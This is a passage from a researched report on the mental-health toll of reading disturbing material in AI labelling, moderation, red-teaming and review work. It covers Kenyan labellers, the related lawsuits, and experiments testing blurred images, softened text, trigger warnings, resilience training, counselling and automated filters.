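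All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of bestiality that took place in front of a child. He said that by Friday "you are disturbed from thinking through that picture". He was reading to choose a label, whereas the volunteers in the experiment by Daniels and colleagues were told to picture the scenes. His task was much closer to what a designer does.

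The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on health. Perrigo saw hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and calculated that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The health claims are based on four anonymous interviews, with no diagnoses. If the four described themselves accurately, the work badly affected at least one in nine of the team, but the interviews can't show whether it affected many more.

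The companies disputed much of this. Sama told Perrigo that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. It also told the news site Quartz that it offered counselling, meditation, prayer and nursing, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023).

The two sides disagree most about the counselling. All four workers said sessions were unhelpful, and rare because managers wanted more output. Two said they could only attend in groups, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that there would be a limit on explicit material. It left mental health care and productivity targets to Sama. Both accounts of the counselling could be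 partly true, because therapists may have been formally available to workers who had no time to see them with 200 passages to finish.

The workers also had a financial reason to continue. Junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. Sama cancelled the project in February 2022, eight months early, after a dispute over a separate request for images, some of which were illegal. OpenAI called that request a miscommunication. Most of the labellers moved to other work that didn't include the bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

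The case shows that text can leave lasting images in the mind of someone who reads it for a living. It is weaker evidence about text invented by a machine, since people wrote most of these passages and some may have described real crimes. At least one passage was fiction, an erotic story in which a villain rapes Batman's sidekick, Robin. The documents record that a labeller asked OpenAI how to classify it, but not whether it upset her.

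### Contractors who judge quality

The Nairobi workers knew they were labelling toxic text, but other workers come across upsetting material while judging the quality of an AI product, as a designer does. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes people hired by a contractor to improve Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. They compare edited images and choose the better one. Many of the requests are sexual, and the pictures users upload often show real women who may not have agreed to the upload or the edits.

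These reviewers' job is to decide whether the model did what the user asked, not to remove such material. That includes deciding whether it enlarged a woman's breasts enough. One complained on an internal message board that it was hard to take the job seriously when it meant choosing "the appropriate bust size". Others came across requests that promoted anorexia, and one wrote, "I recoiled." Another reported a request that seemed intended to produce a suggestive picture of young girls.

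Cox's evidence is fairly good on what the contractors saw. He had their instructions, real prompts, messages they wrote to one another and an interview with an anonymous worker. People writing to colleagues have less reason to exaggerate than people talking to a reporter or suing an employer. But the messages show disgust and annoyance, not illness, and contractors who felt nothing had no reason to post.

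Two features of the job might make it worse than the content alone would. The instructions tell reviewers to trust their gut reaction, which makes it harder to stay detached. Reviewers also have to reward the model for doing well at tasks they may find wrong, whereas moderators can remove such pictures. A designer who tests an image editor could be in the same position as the reviewers, but can usually question whether the product should perform such tasks.

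The work on ChatGPT that Cox reported two weeks earlier is even closer to design. Leaked documents show contractors teaching the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. For this work they read whole conversations, in which people may have confided in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist. OpenAI hides usernames and tries to remove personal details, but acknowledges that some get through. A contractor working on the chatbot's tone may therefore read about a real user's despair.

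### The OpenAI team that reads the darkest chats

Another team at OpenAI, described in the Pulitzer Center article, reads disturbing conversations as its job. The team had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages. Sarah, who compared the job to reading people's diaries, has since left it.

OpenAI has changed what its staff look for. According to the Khaleej Times article, when users first began having long delusional conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI later described human review of threats, which brings reviewers closer to events they might be able to prevent.

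Sarah's comparison with diaries conveys how intimate the reading is, but it doesn't mention any symptoms. The article's headline, which describes the team as reading the chats "too late to help", is more worrying. A reviewer who opens a conversation after the user has died could suffer moral injury, even if nobody could have read it in time. More counselling might ease the guilt, but a larger team would deal with its cause by reading chats sooner.

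Few designers will have this job, but some might read the same chats after something has gone wrong, to find out which feature contributed. They would be reading about real people their own product had failed, which could be much harder than reading invented violence.

### What labellers have reported themselves

Some of the most serious first-hand accounts come from Kenya. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day describing what happened in each frame of pornographic videos. He then worked a second job, posing as an AI companion and exchanging sexual messages with lonely people. He had to switch between male, female, straight and gay characters as an algorithm directed.

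After months of this, Asia had insomnia, PTSD and sexual problems that damaged his marriage. "My body is like, not functioning at all," he said. His second job also involved role-play, but he played a lover for real customers, whereas Pendse and colleagues worry about workers who play villains for a machine. He did both jobs over the same months, so nobody can say how much the role-play contributed. Koebler doesn't say who diagnosed the PTSD.

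Other workers had little idea what they were agreeing to. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) reports that James Oyange, known as Mojez, thought he was joining a call centre but became a moderator for social media companies. Afterwards he would look at people in the street and wonder whether they could do what he had seen in the videos. Woodhams and Duran's model predicts this kind of change.

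*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university science teacher who moderated Facebook posts for Sama and within a few weeks was seeing his friends' faces in the shadows. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that Ephantus Kanyugi, a data labeller, had to zoom in on crime scene photographs to outline dead people's wounds. He said he received no mental health support.

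These four accounts all involve images, video or live contact with other people. They show that content work can coincide with severe symptoms, but add little to the evidence about text.

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 workers from countries including Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany investigated conditions in their own workplaces with their colleagues. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan's contribution covers trauma and drug dependency among Meta's moderators in Nairobi. Colleagues may tell a fellow worker about drug use that they would hide from an employer or a visiting academic. But a researcher who shares their grievances may be less likely to look for people who are content.

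The main report on American workers, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, covers working conditions more than symptoms. The Communications Workers of America produced it with the advocacy group TechEquity, using a survey of 160 data workers and 15 interviews. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they had too little training for. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

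The last figure matters most because people in the United States commonly pay for therapy through an employer's insurance. The union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad, and people with complaints are more likely to answer its survey. But whether an employer provides insurance is a plain fact, so respondents are less likely to be wrong about it than about how stressful their job is.

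### The lawsuits

Workers have taken similar complaints to court. The three main disputes have reached very different stages.

| Defendant | Main allegations | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, in the United States | Moderators developed trauma symptoms because the company failed to protect them | Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million |
| Meta and Sama, in Kenya | Psychological harm, unfair treatment and unlawful dismissal | Meta was still under pressure over the moderators' health in November 2026 |
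| Scale AI, in the United States | Unpaid wages, wrongly treating employees as contractors, and traumatising tasks without enough protection | Cases were under way in October 2025 |

The American case against Facebook began in 2018, when Selena Scola, a former moderator in California, sued, saying the work had given her PTSD. The settlement covered a little over 11,000 current and former moderators in four states and averaged roughly $4,600 each before lawyers' fees. Everyone covered was entitled to at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could claim more.

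Facebook settled without admitting fault, so no court decided whether the work had made anyone ill. The number of people covered doesn't measure how many became ill, because moderators could receive the basic payment without any symptoms. The company was willing to pay $52 million to avoid a trial, which might reflect strong evidence of harm, but also the cost and publicity of fighting thousands of former workers.

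The most striking medical evidence comes from a Kenyan case that about 185 moderators brought in 2023 against Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Sama. Perrigo's investigation into Facebook's moderators had already led to one smaller lawsuit and a successful vote to form a union, according to CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*. Meta argued that, as a foreign company, it was outside the Kenyan courts' reach, but Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that it could face trial there.

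Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined 144 of the claimants. He diagnosed all of them with PTSD, generalised anxiety disorder and major depression. In 81% of cases the PTSD symptoms were severe or extremely severe, mostly at least a year after the person had left the job. The claimants' lawyers filed his reports with the court in December 2024.

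These results are very different from those of Gauthier and colleagues, whose interviewers found PTSD in one of 19 moderators near Seattle. Much of the gap must come from who was examined. The claimants had joined a lawsuit over damage to their health, and 144 of them volunteered for the assessment. They also had worse jobs. The survey by Abdelkadir and colleagues likewise found far more distress among African moderators than among moderators at better-run companies.

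It is still unusual for every person in so large a group to have the same three disorders. The doctor knew he was examining people for a lawsuit, and the claimants had a financial reason to report symptoms. The result would be much more convincing if a second doctor reassessed some of the claimants alongside a comparison group, without knowing who was in which group.

Still, 144 diagnoses is a large number for a team of this size. Sama expected about 200 people in Nairobi to lose their jobs when it gave up its Facebook contract in 2023. More people than that will have done the job over the years, and the rate of diagnosis can't be calculated without knowing how many. If 600 people had done it, for example, at least 24% of them would have been ill.

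Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the dispute over moderators' health in Nairobi was still going on in late 2026. The number of claims has also grown. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes a suit seeking an average of 120 million Kenyan shillings per person. One worker, under the code name MAE, accuses Meta and Sama of intimidation and of dismissing people who didn't comply. These are allegations, and the size of a claim doesn't show how badly anyone was hurt.

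The cases against Scale AI, a large American data-labelling company, are the most relevant to chatbots. The news agency AFP, whose report Dawn published, saw court documents in which plaintiffs said they had to talk to a chatbot about topics such as "How to poison a person?" or "How to commit suicide?" This text-based work is red-teaming or something very like it. Scale AI wouldn't discuss the cases, but said that it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task whenever they choose and provides an anonymous support hotline.

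If Scale AI's account is accurate, its workers had many of the same protections as Anthropic's contented crowdworkers. The disagreement may then be about whether workers could afford to use them.

### How secrecy and insecure work add to the harm

A worker's right to stop a task offers less protection if stopping means losing money. In the American survey, two-thirds of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone who has waited all morning for paid work is unlikely to turn it down because it concerns suicide, so a company can truthfully call a task optional even when almost nobody refuses it.

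Insecure work can also make the effects last longer. A report for the Data Workers' Inquiry describes how the labelling platform Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. Two years later, Sama announced it would dismiss 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Workers who lose their jobs this way may lose their income and their counsellor at the same time. Unemployment may add to their distress, as the survey by Abdelkadir and colleagues suggested.

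Confidentiality agreements could do harm by keeping people from talking. They typically forbid workers to describe their tasks or name the client. Companies have legitimate reasons for this, since the material may contain users' private messages or details of an unreleased product. But in the open survey by Spence and colleagues, moderators who discussed distressing material with coworkers had fewer symptoms. A contractor who works alone at home has no coworkers to talk to, and may believe that telling a spouse or a therapist would break the agreement.

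This explanation is plausible but untested. No study in this field has compared people doing the same work with and without a strict agreement, and workers under strict agreements often also have low pay and tight deadlines. Koebler reports that Kenya's Data Labelers Association wants less restrictive agreements, along with better pay and mental health care.

Employed designers usually sign confidentiality agreements too, but they can talk to teammates who have seen the same outputs, and they still get paid when they close a file. A freelance designer who tests prompts alone for a client has neither advantage, and may have more in common with a contractor.

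### Who gets to speak

Secrecy also affects the evidence by determining which workers the public hears from. Perrigo's four witnesses stayed anonymous for fear of losing their livelihoods, and Cox's Copilot source wasn't allowed to speak to the press. Readers can't check what these sources say about their health or whether they had symptoms before they took the job.

Workers who do give their names are often organisers. Asia is secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, Kanyugi is its vice-president, and Oyange is trying to form a union. Campaigners have a reason to tell the worst stories, and a labeller who found the job dull and harmless is unlikely to lead a campaign or interest a newspaper. The organisers' accounts may still be true, and people who complain publicly about powerful clients take a risk.

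The same people also appear in several reports. Asia and Oyange both spoke to reporters and wrote for the Data Workers' Inquiry, as did Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan labeller who appears in the AFP article. A dozen reports can therefore contain far fewer than a dozen independent witnesses, and an increase in articles doesn't mean that the harm is spreading.

Many people who were harmed may also never speak up. Those who are badly ill may avoid reporters along with every other reminder of the job. Migrants may fear losing their permits, and anyone who still needs the work has good reason to keep quiet. These sources are strong evidence that some people suffer severely, particularly where the material is graphic, quotas are high and help is hard to get, but they can't be used to estimate how many people do.

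None of the witnesses in these reports and lawsuits is a product designer. This may be because designers are rarely hurt. Or it may be because designers who are upset by a chatbot's replies can change teams or see a therapist on the company's health plan, and so never need to contact a lawyer or a journalist. They may also worry that complaining would make them look unsuited to a well-paid career. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask designers directly, in confidence and without their managers' involvement.

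## Tests of tools, warnings, training and counselling

When workers complained, Sama pointed to its counsellors, and Scale AI to its warnings and hotline. Neither defence is worth much unless these measures work. Researchers have tested several of them, mostly on moderators or on volunteers doing a moderator's job for half an hour. The most careful experiments have found little benefit, and the more encouraging results come from studies that can't separate the measure's effect from other causes. Gauthier and colleagues want trials of further changes, such as adjusting the pace of work to the material, and think red-teamers should get the same protections as moderators.

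### Blurred and grey images

Facebook lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey. Colour makes pictures more arousing, and blurring can hide wounds and faces, so both changes might make the images less upsetting. The changes might also make the images harder to judge. In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) set out to find how little of an image people need to see to identify it correctly.

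Early tests of altering images had mixed results, according to Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan had working moderators review unaltered images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. The 76 who switched to grey images reported more positive feelings afterwards. The 37 who switched to blurred images reported less positive feelings and found the blur frustrating. Neither change affected negative feelings.

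A year later, Das and colleagues compared six groups of volunteers. People who could adjust the blur on each image with a slider ended in a better mood than people who saw the originals, but people given a fixed blur did not. In another study, viewers found surgical photographs less repulsive when a filter made them look like paintings. The viewers rated both versions, so they could easily guess which one they were supposed to prefer.

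Lewitzka and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each person only one format. They recruited 309 Americans online and randomly assigned 103 to unaltered images, 104 to grey ones and 102 to blurred ones. Participants learned rules based on Facebook's and judged 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, rating their mood and anxiety before and after. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind uninvited.

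The format made no significant difference to mood, anxiety or the number of intrusive memories. Using standard assumptions about how big an effect might be, Lewitzka and colleagues calculated that the results for negative mood were about 20 times more likely if the format had no effect than if it had some. For intrusive memories, the figure was about 10. The blurred group had the most intrusive memories, though the difference could be due to chance. People in that group said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which might cancel out any benefit of not seeing them.

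In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, as Facebook's moderators can. Seventy per cent chose unaltered images, and about half of those who did said they wanted to judge accurately. Again, mood and anxiety changed by similar amounts whichever format people chose. The 110 who chose blurred or grey images averaged 8.8 intrusive memories in five minutes, compared with 9.2 for the rest, and found their memories somewhat more distressing (effect size 0.31).

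This second result doesn't show that altered images cause distress. Squeamish people were probably more likely to choose them, and might have felt even worse after seeing the originals. This could have hidden a benefit, but the first experiment, which assigned the format at random, found none. People who chose altered images thought the change had reduced the impact on them, although the questionnaires didn't show this. A company that only asks its staff whether a tool helps could therefore easily conclude that it does.

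Accuracy barely differed between unaltered, grey and blurred images. Out of 14 images that clearly broke the rules, people in the first experiment correctly identified an average of 13.56 when the images were unaltered, 13.43 when they were grey and 13.45 when they were blurred. However, Lewitzka and colleagues had replaced or sharpened any image that people couldn't make out when it was blurred, and they excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong. This made almost perfect scores likely in every group. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) points out that in real work, blurring often hides what a moderator needs to see.

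The experiments tested a fixed blur and a single choice that applied to every image, so they don't rule out a benefit from adjusting each image separately, which seemed to help in the slider study. They also covered only the first few minutes after the task, and only about 6% of the participants had ever worked as moderators. Still, they are the best tests of image changes so far, and they give a company little reason to rely on a grey filter to protect its staff.

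### Softening the text

For chatbot replies, the nearest equivalent to blurring an image or removing its colour is to hide or replace the worst words, because reviewers can't judge blurred text. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 80 people in South Korea, 11 of whom had moderated an online community. Participants decided whether to keep or delete each of 100 comments, half of them hateful, for an imaginary news site.

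Park and colleagues divided the participants into four groups of 20. The first group read the original comments. The second read them with a grey box in place of the targeted group's name. The third read versions in which a language model had replaced the offensive expressions with milder ones, so that Korea's "downfall" became its "embarrassing moment". The fourth got both changes but could click to see the original words.

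The mood scale in the table runs from −24 to 24, with higher scores for better moods. Higher fatigue scores mean more fatigue.

| What people read | Mood before and after | Fatigue before and after | Correct decisions | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 12.0 → 2.0 | 2.6 → 9.1 | 79% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 10.7 → 2.7 | 2.3 → 6.2 | 75% | 18.1 |
| Insults softened | 10.4 → 0.2 | 2.8 → 8.4 | 80% | 26.1 |
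| Both, with originals on request | 10.4 → −0.3 | 3.8 → 10.5 | 79% | 25.2 |

Mood fell sharply in every group, and neither mood nor fatigue differed significantly between groups afterwards. People rated the altered comments as less hateful, at about 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.9 for the originals. This mainly shows that the altered comments were milder, as Park and colleagues intended, not that reading them did less harm.

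One likely reason for the disappointing result is that softening the insults slowed the work. People spent about 44% longer on softened comments than on the originals, partly because they tried to work out what the writer had originally said. They read milder hate for longer, and the guessing also tired them.

The experiment was also small, with 20 people in each group, so a comparison of two groups was likely to detect a difference only if it was very large, around 0.9 standard deviations. Hiding the target might have a smaller benefit. The mood of the group with hidden targets fell by 8 points instead of 10, its fatigue rose the least, and it took no longer than the group with the originals. These results could be due to chance, but they justify a larger trial, ideally with readers who belong to the groups under attack. One participant said that comments about their own gender would hurt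 more if the target were visible.

Three-quarters of participants agreed that the softened text protected their wellbeing, and one said, "When I read the softened expressions, I don't really feel offended." Several people who read the originals worried about absorbing the commenters' opinions, and some participants thought the softening prevented this. Effects on opinions could matter as much as effects on mood, but nobody measured participants' opinions before and after they read the text.

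The bigger difficulty for designers is that they have to judge the exact wording, so someone adjusting a chatbot's tone can't work from a paraphrase. Hiding who a comment is about also makes it harder to judge, because "incompetent" may be fair criticism of a minister but a slur against a nationality. Participants who couldn't see the original comments wanted to delete some they had kept once they learned that the hidden word was itself an insult.

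Hiding words but letting the reader reveal them would suit design work better. A designer could see that a reply contained a slur and rewrite the prompt without reading it. However, only about a third of the people who had this option thought it protected them. Half of the interviewees in that group said they often looked at the original text because they felt responsible for judging correctly, and designers would probably do the same.

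### Content warnings

A warning changes what the reader expects but not the text itself. Most experiments on short written warnings have found no benefit, although Ehlers and Clark's theory suggests that changing expectations should help, and police analysts value a colleague's warning about a bad case.

Trigger warnings tell people that material may stir up memories or emotions connected with their past. The main evidence on them comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023). According to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, the researchers screened 236 abstracts and included 12 studies, most of which randomly assigned people to see a warning or not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* summarises the results, which cover four separate effects.

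| Effect | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before the material | 5 | Higher with a warning |
| Distress after the material | 9 | No difference |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | No difference |
| Understanding the text | 3 | No difference |

The brief rise in anxiety shows that people noticed the warnings and took them seriously, but it didn't prepare them for what followed. Bridgland thinks this is because warnings tell people that they may be distressed but not what to do about it. She is studying whether training in managing emotions would make warnings more useful.

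Most of these studies measured distress immediately, so they can't show whether a warning reduces nightmares a week later. There is less evidence on memories, but it also suggests that warnings make little difference. *Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful* (2019) reports similar numbers of intrusive memories with and without warnings, including among people with a history of trauma. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes a recent experiment which found that wording affects how people respond to distressing material, though the warnings still didn't reduce distress.

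People also overestimate how often they will use a warning to avoid something. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students expected that a warning would lead them to avoid the material. But Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. After seeing a warning, they looked at the content nearly 90% of the time, mostly out of curiosity. Flinders University's *Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (2023) reports that vulnerable users were no more likely than others to use Instagram's warning screens to avoid upsetting images. In one experiment described in the British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?*, people preferred articles that carried a warning.

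These findings about avoidance don't fully apply to work. Curiosity may explain why a teenager opens one hidden post, but it's unlikely to last through a queue of 500, and reviewers often have to look whether they're curious or not. The findings are more relevant to tasks that people may skip, because they suggest that many people will do them anyway. Anthropic's reviewers, for instance, could skip a conversation after seeing a preview of it. A preview gives more information than a standard notice, and one earlier study cited in *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* suggests that extra information makes people more likely to stay away.

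The police analysts' warnings also differ from those in the experiments, because a colleague who has read the case can say exactly what is in it and stay to talk afterwards. A line of text at the top of a spreadsheet may not help as much.

There is still reason to tell people what they will read, because a warning lets them decide whether to take a job even if it doesn't calm them. A designer who has recovered from an eating disorder may want a colleague to test the dieting prompts. She can only ask if she knows about them beforehand, even if the notice makes her more anxious for a minute. A warning works as information if people understand it and are free to say no. Experiments that measure distress don't test this.

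For *SURE*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed thousands of dangerous questions and model replies in Korean. They told the company that hired their crowdworkers to explain what the data was for and that it might contain harmful content. This is a reasonable start on informed consent, but they don't report whether anyone turned the work down or lost pay for doing so.

Warnings also work badly when most of the material is harmless. The designer in the earlier illustration has 800 outputs to read, 24 of them harmful. After a general notice at the start, the designer will read for hours at a time without seeing anything harmful. A notice on each harmful output would be more useful, but it requires identifying those outputs first.

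### Resilience training

Training, unlike filters and warnings, is meant to help people cope better with upsetting content. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* describes the longest test, which covered 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. They attended regular sessions during paid time on topics such as calming the nervous system, teamwork and how people talk to themselves. Attendance was between 80% and 90%. TaskUs surveyed staff every six months from May 2022 to November 2023.

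Average scores for secondary traumatic stress barely changed. On a scale from 10 to 50, where 22 or less counts as low, they were 21.1 in the first three months of the job, 21.5 at five to ten months and 21.2 at 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose by about 1.2 points on a similar scale, and satisfaction from helping others fell by about 1.6. Resilience, which the training was meant to build, also fell slightly. These changes were small, with effect sizes of about 0.2 to 0.3.

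The researchers, who all worked for TaskUs, think the programme probably helped to keep trauma symptoms stable. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows whether symptoms would have stayed stable without it. The researchers compare their results with earlier reports of distress among moderators, but those moderators did different work at different companies. TaskUs also uses a psychological test to hire people who seem likely to cope, which could explain the stable scores.

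The researchers argue that denying some moderators the training would have been unethical. This is a fair objection to leaving people without help for a year, but TaskUs could have started the programme at different sites in a random order, a few months apart, and compared moderators already in it with those still waiting. The researchers also suggest comparing different programmes or different amounts of training.

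Drop-out makes the results harder to interpret. Only 131 of the 311 moderators took a third survey. Some of the others joined too late, and some may have left the company or chosen not to answer, but the researchers can't tell how many there were of each. The 131 already had lower trauma scores at the first survey, with an average of 20.2, compared with about 21.8 for the other 180, as calculated from the published averages.

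The flat average therefore comes partly from comparing different people. Among the 131 who answered all three times, trauma scores rose from 20.2 to 21.2. That rise could be due to chance, but the true rise could also be as large as 2.7 points. These 131 people were followed for only about 11 months on average; the 18 months is the length of the whole series of surveys. The first survey came about two months into the job, too late to detect any harm done in the first weeks.

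Most moderators in this programme had fairly low scores for about a year, whereas other moderators have fared badly. The study can't show that the training kept the scores low. A designer who reads a few harmful outputs a week would probably gain even less from the training, because there is less distress to prevent, and regular sessions would take more time than the upsetting reading.

### Talking to colleagues and seeing a counsellor

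According to Pendse and colleagues, Spence and colleagues found that moderators who talked to their colleagues were less distressed, as were those whose employer made mental health services available. But moderators who used the services weren't significantly less distressed than those who didn't.

People mostly see a counsellor because they already feel bad. A one-time survey therefore compares people who were ill enough to seek help with people who weren't, which can make even effective counselling look useless.

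Suppose that 100 moderators answer the CORE-10, the distress questionnaire in Spence's surveys. Before anyone gets help, 50 would score 20 and the other 50 would score 12. Forty of the distressed moderators see a counsellor, and so do 10 of the others. Counselling lowers the distressed moderators' scores by 6 points, to 14, and makes no difference to the rest. The averages are then:

- used counselling: (40 × 14 + 10 × 12) / 50 = 13.6
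- didn't use it: (10 × 20 + 40 × 12) / 50 = 13.6

The survey would show no difference, even though counselling had helped 40 people a great deal. These numbers are invented, and the real services may have been poor, but the survey can't show whether they were. To find out, researchers would need to measure distress before and after counselling and compare the change with that of equally distressed people still waiting for an appointment.

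The same problem could make talking to colleagues look more helpful than it is, since people who feel well are more likely to chat. There are still good reasons to think it helps. Colleagues know what the work is like, they are there when something awful appears on the screen, and talking to them doesn't require an appointment.

Counsellors often have none of these advantages. Some moderators worry about traumatising the counsellor with what they describe, and others want to leave work at work. Many fear that what they say will get back to their employer. A company could fix this last problem by using an outside service and explaining exactly what the service reports back. This might be a better use of money than paying for more of the sessions people already avoid.

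Peer support is the easiest of these measures to adapt for designers, who usually work in teams and can show one another an output. The evidence for it is only correlational, but it costs very little. However, a colleague who hears about the output is exposed to it too, so it makes sense to ask before sharing the details.

### Breaks, pleasant pictures and Tetris

Some researchers have tried to improve people's mood during breaks. Park and colleagues describe a test in which volunteers labelled videos of car accidents and watched pleasant clips, such as landscapes and baby animals, between them. The clips reduced their negative feelings. But when another team showed cute or relaxing images to moderators of sexist, racist and threatening text, the images didn't help. Moderators with more than two years' experience even reported more stress, according to the TaskUs researchers.

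That second test is closer to a designer's work because the material was text. One possible explanation is that seeing a kitten does little to help a reader who is still thinking about an insult. The kitten may also seem patronising to someone who has done the job for years.

Playing Tetris soon after seeing something upsetting might weaken the mental images before they settle into memory. To fit the falling blocks together, players have to picture them and turn them in their minds, which uses some of the same mental capacity as picturing a scene. Psychologists have tested the idea mainly with trauma films. In the best-known experiments, people who played Tetris afterwards had fewer intrusive memories over the following days than people who didn't.

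Those results don't transfer easily to people who review outputs. A volunteer watches one film and then plays Tetris, while a red-teamer may see something new and unpleasant every few minutes and can't stop to play each time. Zhang and colleagues include Tetris in a list of tools for reducing the effects of exposure, but give no result for it. The TaskUs programme also had sessions on visual games, but these were one of about ten topics, so their effect can't be separated from the rest.

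There is less reason to expect Tetris to help with text, unless the reader vividly pictures what it describes, as one of the labellers in Nairobi clearly did. It is unlikely to help with a stereotype or with guilt, because neither depends on an image. Playing it after a graphic output is cheap and harmless, but there isn't enough evidence for a company to count it as protection.

### Letting software read first

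The most direct way to protect people is to give them less to read. A classifier is a program trained on examples that people have labelled. It scores each new output for how likely it is to be harmful and flags those above a chosen threshold. A model grader is a language model that receives the rules and the output and returns a verdict, often with a reason. Either can check 800 outputs before a person opens any of them.

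Software can also write some of the unpleasant material. Han and colleagues used language models to write some of the replies in their set, partly so that crowdworkers would see less harmful content. People still labelled the original replies and corrected the generated ones that didn't match the intended safety score. Han and colleagues don't say how much reading this saved.

Returning to the designer's 800 outputs, suppose that a filter catches 90% of the 24 harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the 776 harmless ones. (Both rates are made up.)

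| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 21.6 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Harmless | 38.8 | 737.2 | 776 |
| Total | 60.4 | 739.6 | 800 |

The filter misses two or three harmful outputs, which the designer then sees without warning. About one in 300 unflagged outputs is harmful, compared with one in 33 without the filter, so the designer has even less reason to expect one. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful outputs but also flag more harmless ones, and people soon start to ignore a filter whose warnings are usually wrong.

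How much the filter protects the designer depends on what happens to the 60 flagged outputs. If someone has to judge them all, to see what went wrong or whether the filter was right, people still read all 24 harmful outputs. But about 22 of those are now flagged, so the designer can choose when to read them, share them with a colleague or leave them to someone else. If the designer only needs to know which version of a prompt causes the most trouble, counting the flagged outputs may be enough. Reading one in five of the flagged outputs to check the filter would mean seeing about four harmful ones, plus the two or three that the filter missed.

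Filters easily catch slurs and threats but have more trouble with meaning that depends on context. Park and colleagues cite a test of a toxicity classifier that at first seemed able to rank a toxic comment above a harmless one 95% of the time. The figure fell to 73% after researchers accounted for people sometimes changing their answer when they label the same comment twice. Filters also tend to flag people who quote an insult to object to it. In 2024, the social network X removed more than two million posts for hate speech, and software handled only 0.25% of them without a person.

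Newer language models handle context much better than the programs behind these figures, so the figures are a poor guide to what a good grader would miss today. But even a better filter won't detect a stereotype like the one in the job references if it checks one output at a time. A grader that checks all the references together and counts the adjectives could find it, and would spare the designer the most tedious part of the reading.

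People also have to train and check the software. OpenAI's filter for toxic language needed examples labelled by the workers in Nairobi, so protecting later readers meant exposing those workers to toxic text. One set of labels can be used to filter millions of outputs, which reduces harm overall but doesn't help the people who did the labelling. A new product with its own rules may need new labels, and the product team may have to provide them.

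Pendse and colleagues worry that automated red-teaming will leave people with the most disturbing work. Programs are good at repeating attacks like the ones they learned from, so human testers may have to look for harms that rarely appear in the training data. Testers could then see stranger and more extreme material, with fewer ordinary outputs in between. This is still a prediction, and unusual material isn't always upsetting. Many of the cases that software can't classify are just ambiguous, such as a joke that might or might not be about immigrants.

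Park and colleagues cite research in which professional moderators often preferred a few severe cases to many mildly offensive ones, because the mild ones took more time and thought. A filter that removed only the obvious cases would leave moderators with the work they often like less. The number of harmful outputs a filter removes is therefore an incomplete measure of how much it helps. A team that installs one should also ask its reviewers how they find the remaining work.

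## Protocols proposed and in use

A protocol combines measures such as filters, warnings, breaks and counselling into rules about who reads what, when, and with what help. Researchers, companies and unions have proposed several. Nobody appears to have tested a whole protocol, so the case for each rests on reasoning and on tests and surveys of its individual measures.

### The AURA framework

Zhang and colleagues turned the complaints from their survey and interviews into a framework of eight recommendations in four categories.

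| Category | Recommendations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Tell applicants how the content may affect them; train people at the start and throughout | Describe the types of content in the job advert |
| Tooling | Let people adjust tools to their own sensitivity; keep improving the tools from their feedback | Show one image at a time |
| Adaptive wellness | Offer support that suits very different reactions; help colleagues get to know one another | A table of craft materials; a free monthly team lunch |
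| Retention | Show people what good their work does; set out career paths | A weekly newsletter on what the team achieved |

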